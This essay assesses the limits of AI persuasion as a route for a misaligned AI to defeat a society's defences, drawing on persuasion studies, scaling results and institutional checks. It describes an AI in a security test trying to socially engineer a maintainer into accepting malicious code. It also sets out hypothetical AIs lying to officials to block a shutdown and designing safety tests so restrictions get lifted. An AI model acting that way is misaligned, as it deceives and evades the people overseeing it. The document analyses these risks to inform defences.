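A far more capable AI would probably escape some of these limits but not all. It could win over more of the people who listened to it and get more small favours from them. It could not directly convince anyone who never heard it, and it would struggle to outargue a rival of similar ability. Control over what people see and hear would overcome both obstacles, but an AI might gain that control through usefulness, money or hacking rather than persuasion. Institutions that divide a decision among people with independent advice would be hard to beat either way.

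### What counts as superhuman

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli quotes the prediction and thinks it has come true in theory but not in practice.

Linch sets a stricter standard. An October 2026 assessment for the research organisation Forethought sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers.

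| Tier | Linch's examples |
|---|---|
| Median human | An ordinary person |
| Median professional | A typical salesperson making sales, or a typical diplomat negotiating |
| Peak human | Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton discussing politics in person |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak in several important ways |

An AI could reach Linch's top tier of persuasion by being, for example, substantially better than Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It wouldn't need hypnotic powers or tricks that hijack the brain. Linch placed the AI of September 2026 between the two lowest tiers, using a broad definition of persuasion that includes founding movements. In a follow-up, Linch rated AI between professional and peak level in laboratory conversations but kept the lower rating outside the laboratory.

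Linch gives two main reasons for the lower rating. AI persuasion has had few visible effects on the world, and people whose jobs depend on persuasion have adopted AI about as quickly as other office workers. Software engineers have adopted it much faster, and Linch would expect the same in sales or marketing if AI could already do many of the tasks as well as a professional.

Companies' uptake of AI is a useful check because they have money at stake, but it isn't decisive. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a sales manager who hands clients over to a chatbot may not find out for months that they are leaving. That delay alone might make the manager hold back.

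### Why tests may understate the danger

Researchers can't ethically test some of the methods most likely to work, such as having an AI befriend lonely people for a year and then exploit them, impersonate someone's daughter, or talk a person into dropping every friend who disagrees. Con artists and cult leaders do these things, so experiments probably underestimate what a ruthless persuader could do. The covert Reddit accounts, which invented life stories, were apparently more persuasive than the same model in a safer test.

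The training in these experiments has also been modest. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build a scoring model that picked the most persuasive reply at each turn. They call their gains in persuasion a lower bound, because the model could choose only among replies written under the same instructions and so could not, for example, switch from statistics to a story halfway through a conversation. A popular chatbot could collect that many conversations quickly, though its owner would seldom learn what users believed afterwards.

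An AI model has already tried to persuade someone without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a cyber security test in which a model went beyond its permitted actions. It tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source software project into accepting malicious code, a tactic known as social engineering. The incident is evidence of what models will attempt, but it doesn't show exceptional skill. Still, it resembles persuading a few decision-makers rather than a whole society, since the model needed only one person's approval.

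A long relationship with an AI may affect people in ways that a ten-minute conversation does not. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AISI studies that followed people over time. Participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, a pattern Gausen compares to addiction. Attachment was strongest with an AI that was only moderately relationship-seeking, so a company could not strengthen the bond indefinitely by making its chatbot more affectionate. These findings concern attachment, and people can be very attached to someone without being influenced by their political views.

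### Persuasion that needs little or no lying

An AI could change what people expect each other to do. Linch gives the example of a coup in which each general believes that the others support it. If they all act on that belief, it becomes true. An AI that carried messages between officials might try this in an emergency by telling each of them that the others had decided against a shutdown. The trick would fail once two of them spoke on a phone line the AI didn't control.

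Linch also includes persuasion by choosing which true facts come to light. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out in 2011 how far this can go against a perfectly rational listener. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is safe, and will lift a restriction if that chance reaches 50%. The AI gets to design the safety test. It chooses one that every safe system passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. The chance of a pass is

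0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of the systems that pass are safe, so a pass raises the official's estimate to exactly 50%. The official understands the test and believes nothing false, yet lifts the restriction 60% of the time.

The same mathematics limits the AI's chance of getting the restriction lifted to the official's starting belief divided by the belief required to act, however clever the test. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If the official insisted on 95% confidence, the limit would be 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 32%. A more intelligent AI could exceed these limits only by finding an official who misread the evidence or forgot who had designed the test.

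### Why words may have limited power

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. He is surely right, but few accounts of AI catastrophe need anything so extreme, and an AI adviser could talk to people for years. His example is more useful as a reminder that intelligence has to act through some channel and can be limited by it, just as a brilliant chess program that started with half its pieces could lose to a mediocre player.

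Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests. He reasons that listeners would have stopped paying attention if speakers had regularly exploited them, so humans evolved ways to compare what they hear with what they already believe and to remember who has been reliable. When something disrupts these checks, he argues, people become more stubborn rather than more suggestible. In his view, most propaganda fails or tells people what they were already inclined to accept, and many odd beliefs barely affect what the believers do. The record of election campaigns and the backlash against Nazi radio in some German cities both fit this argument well.

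Mercier's argument applies less well to an AI adviser than to a demagogue. People judge speakers partly by their track record, and an AI can build an excellent one by being honest until it first deceives someone. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that officials who checked everything the AI told them would fall behind those who trusted it. Experimental participants could also hardly tell an AI's true claims from its false ones. But they had nothing at stake, and might have checked more carefully if their savings had been at risk.

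There is better evidence for a narrower limit, that persuasion depends on having facts and arguments to offer. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. One version supplied relevant facts and counterarguments but wasn't instructed to persuade, and belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard version. A concise version wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but it was roughly as effective as the standard one. Only the version that had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse.

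These comparisons could have missed differences of a few points, but they suggest that brilliant rhetoric adds little, at least on this subject. An AI with a weak case would have to find misleading facts or make some up. The concise version also succeeded, which is some evidence against the idea that persuasion comes from the number of claims.

Persuasive skill also seems to vary little among humans. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, after excluding chance variation, persuasiveness within each group had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Random members of the public moved listeners by 4.7 points and coached debaters by 9.7, so years of competition and weeks of preparation added about 5 points. The AI that wrote at human speed did as well as the coached debaters. Such different persuaders may have reached the same level because there is a limit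 to how much anyone can persuade a stranger in about 300 words.

The unrestricted AI got past that level by writing more, and it has limited room to add more. It averaged 294 words per message over 6.5 exchanges, or about 1,900 words, which takes eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern held, doubling the claims again would add another 2.6 points and could leave the reader with no time to reply.

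### What larger models add

Bigger models have brought diminishing returns, especially for single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. They measured a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. A message from an average-sized model moved people by 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters would add

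1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

Each further gain of 2.9 points would take another tenfold increase.

Even this forecast may be too high for the largest models. The formula predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, would be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion. But in direct comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model was about as persuasive as either of them. Bocconi University's description of the version published in a journal in 2025 gives a lower forecast, with the best-fitting curve suggesting that going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion might add less than one point.

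The likely reason is that small models sometimes wrote garbled messages, strayed off the subject or failed to argue for the side they were given, while the largest models had stopped making such mistakes and had nothing more to gain by avoiding them. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these failures, size no longer made a significant difference. They put the ceiling for a single message at roughly 12 points, but thought that training a model to persuade, which they had not done, might raise it.

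Size seems to matter somewhat more in conversation. If the trend in the *Science* study held, a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest in 2025 would move people 3.2 points further. Changes in post-training had already produced a slightly larger gain between two versions of GPT-4o. The newer version moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, thought to be considerably larger, moved them by 10.5. A company that wanted a more persuasive model would do better to improve its post-training than to make it bigger.

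### How much ability would be enough?

One online essay divides persuasive ability into levels, from worse than an ordinary person up to complete control of someone's behaviour. At the highest level, a burst of noise could make a listener pick up an axe and start swinging it. The author would be very surprised if this were possible. An AI would have to know the state of a particular brain in great detail, predict how it would react and produce that reaction through text or sound alone. The highest level the author finds plausible is that of history's most charismatic leaders, with the AI adapting its approach to each listener and coordinating it across a population.

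Such leaders may have owed less of their influence to talent than it seems. Rasputin found a frightened royal couple who believed he could heal their son. Steve Jobs had remarkable products to sell, and dictators could put a poster on every street corner. An AI that copied only how these people talked might not get their results.

The essay that proposed the head of an AI company as an easy target also considers how little ability an AI would need. Its author argues that an AI could wait for the right circumstances. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him an opportunity, and AI may itself cause enough unemployment and upheaval to create another. The author admits that adults rarely convert to a new creed, and that religions have grown largely through births and conquest. But chatbots have already drawn some users into delusions that wrecked their lives.

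This lower bar matters more, because most ways to disable a society's defences don't require mind control. In a discussion of the essay, one reader suggests that an AI that still needed humans to run the economy could convince them that the alignment problem was solved. They would then build the robots that would replace them. Many people would like to believe the problem was solved, and the claim might even sound like good news from a reliable source. But the ease of persuading hopeful executives is little evidence that an AI could persuade a suspicious public, or regulators whose job is to doubt such announcements.

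### When AIs argue with each other

A persuasive AI might face an equally persuasive opponent. Suppose two AIs, both better than any human debater, argue on opposite sides of a shutdown law. Each would move listeners by 14 points if they heard nothing else. If the effects offset each other, opinion does not move. If one AI improves to 20 points while the other stays at 14, opinion moves by 6 points, but if both improve to 20, it does not move. In this simple model, an AI gains nothing from superhuman persuasion unless it is more persuasive than its opponent.

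Real arguments may not cancel so neatly. Some safety researchers hope that truth has an advantage when two capable AIs argue before a human judge, a method called AI debate. The conspiracy experiments offer some support for this hope, since a second AI more than reversed the beliefs the first had induced. But the second AI spoke last and was arguing for the truth. In most other experiments, participants heard only one AI, so there is little evidence about what happens when both sides have one.

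*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that rival AIs can be relied on to counter a persuasive one. A politician who watched two AIs contradict each other might lose faith in both, pick a favourite or be unable to decide. Indecision would be enough for an AI whose only goal was to delay a shutdown. The essay still recommends putting AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies and report them to humans. It also advises governments against giving an AI a large memory shared across departments, because that would help its copies coordinate on the same story.

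### The limits one by one

A persuader must overcome six obstacles to get a society to drop a defence. Greater skill would help with some of them, and control of communication channels would help with others.

| Limit | What greater skill would do | What control of channels would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Little | Overcome it |
| Acceptance | Overcome part of it | Help, by hiding contrary evidence |
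| Decay | Little | Overcome much of it, through repetition |
| Rival messages | Overcome them only with a clear lead | Overcome them, if it silences rivals |
| Action | Produce more cheap actions, few costly ones | Little |
| Institutions | Help where one person decides | Help only if it covers everyone who decides |

A far more capable AI would still be limited by how many people it reaches. If 1% of voters talk to a campaign's AI, the conversations alone cannot cut support for a law by more than one percentage point, even if every listener changes sides. If the AI converts 20 of every 100 listeners, support falls by 0.2 points. Doubling that conversion rate would increase the fall to 0.4 points, while reaching half the electorate at the original rate would increase it to 10. A more capable AI could draw more people into conversation with a better opening message, but Hackenburg and colleagues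 expect platforms to tighten their checks on who can contact whom as AI becomes more powerful. An AI would have a better chance of reaching many people if it were a product they already wanted to use.

Greater skill would partly overcome people's reluctance to accept an AI's arguments. In the comparison with experts, people who initially disagreed could still be persuaded. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among participants a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions, compared with 3.7 points among those three-quarters of the way up. A more capable AI could find better evidence and explain it more clearly. It would have a harder time persuading people when the evidence was against it, or when agreeing would mean losing a job or a friend.

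Greater skill at persuasion has not clearly made the effects last longer. Most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had faded after several months, as had the human persuaders'. To maintain a change in opinion, a persuader has to repeat its efforts, which requires a lasting channel such as a daily assistant or a news feed. This fading would offer almost no protection in an emergency, because people would act before the effect wore off.

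Having to get people to act is a weak obstacle for an AI when the request is small. It is a much stronger one when an official would have to risk prison, because that risk remains after the conversation ends. An AI might offer money, make threats or promise a powerful job, but then it would depend more on resources than on eloquence. The difficulty of getting people to act also doesn't protect public vigilance, which disappears when people do nothing.

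Institutions resist persuasion best when several people must agree. If an AI had a 50% chance of fooling any one official, requiring three to approve would reduce its chance of success to 0.5³, or 12.5%, provided they judged independently. But if all three got their briefings from the same AI, its chance could stay close to 50%. A government that bought all its officials the same assistant could therefore lose most of this protection, even if its approval rules stayed the same.

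### Where extrapolation fails

A trend measured in one format is weak evidence about the next. The 2024 study of single messages gave good reason to expect only small gains from larger models in that format, but it did not show how much conversation would add. Voice, video or a companion that someone has known for years might bring another jump that could not be predicted from the trend in text conversations.

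Researchers could also mistake the end of their measuring scale for a limit on persuasion. A person who starts at 80 on a 100-point scale can move at most 20 points towards agreement. As persuaders improve, more people will reach the end of the scale, so average results will flatten out even if the AI is still getting better.

Rapid AI progress in mathematics and programming is an unreliable guide to progress in persuasion, because a computer can often check a proof or a program quickly, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems. Finding out whether a year-long friendship with an AI changed someone's politics takes at least a year. An AI could practise on simulated people, but it might only learn to persuade the simulation. The slow feedback should limit progress most in the long-term methods that experiments can't test, unless an AI learned from a vast number of users at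 once.

Persuasion may also matter less by the time it becomes superhuman. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do AI research entirely by itself. An AI that capable might get past a society's defences by technical means. Persuasion would then be only one of its methods, as Barnes argued.

### What would change this judgement

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 SD, which can serve as a benchmark for newer models. If those models shifted opinion by even 0.2 SD in ordinary use, scarce attention would look like a weak defence. There would be much less reason to fear that skill alone could overcome scarce attention if the figure stayed near 0.03 through several more generations of models.

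Experiments with competing AIs would be just as useful. Researchers could let people hear the newest model on one side of an issue and a slightly older one on the other, then swap sides. If people moved 10 points towards whichever side had the newer model, even a small lead in capability could be dangerous. If they moved towards whichever side had the more accurate claims, rival AIs would offer real protection.

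Researchers could test how well an AI persuades decision-makers by having volunteers play ministers for a month. One of their AI advisers would have secret instructions to discredit a colleague, and half the volunteers would also have a human adviser who used no AI. Comparing the two groups would show how much independent advice helps, which experiments on public opinion cannot show.

It would also be alarming if half of a change in people's opinions on a policy lasted six months, or if an AI campaign on a ballot measure moved the vote by several points among everyone it targeted, including those who never replied. The earliest warning might come from business. If companies began replacing their best salespeople and fundraisers with AI as eagerly as they have adopted it for programming, they would probably be responding to their own financial results, which could appear well before any change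 in the polls.
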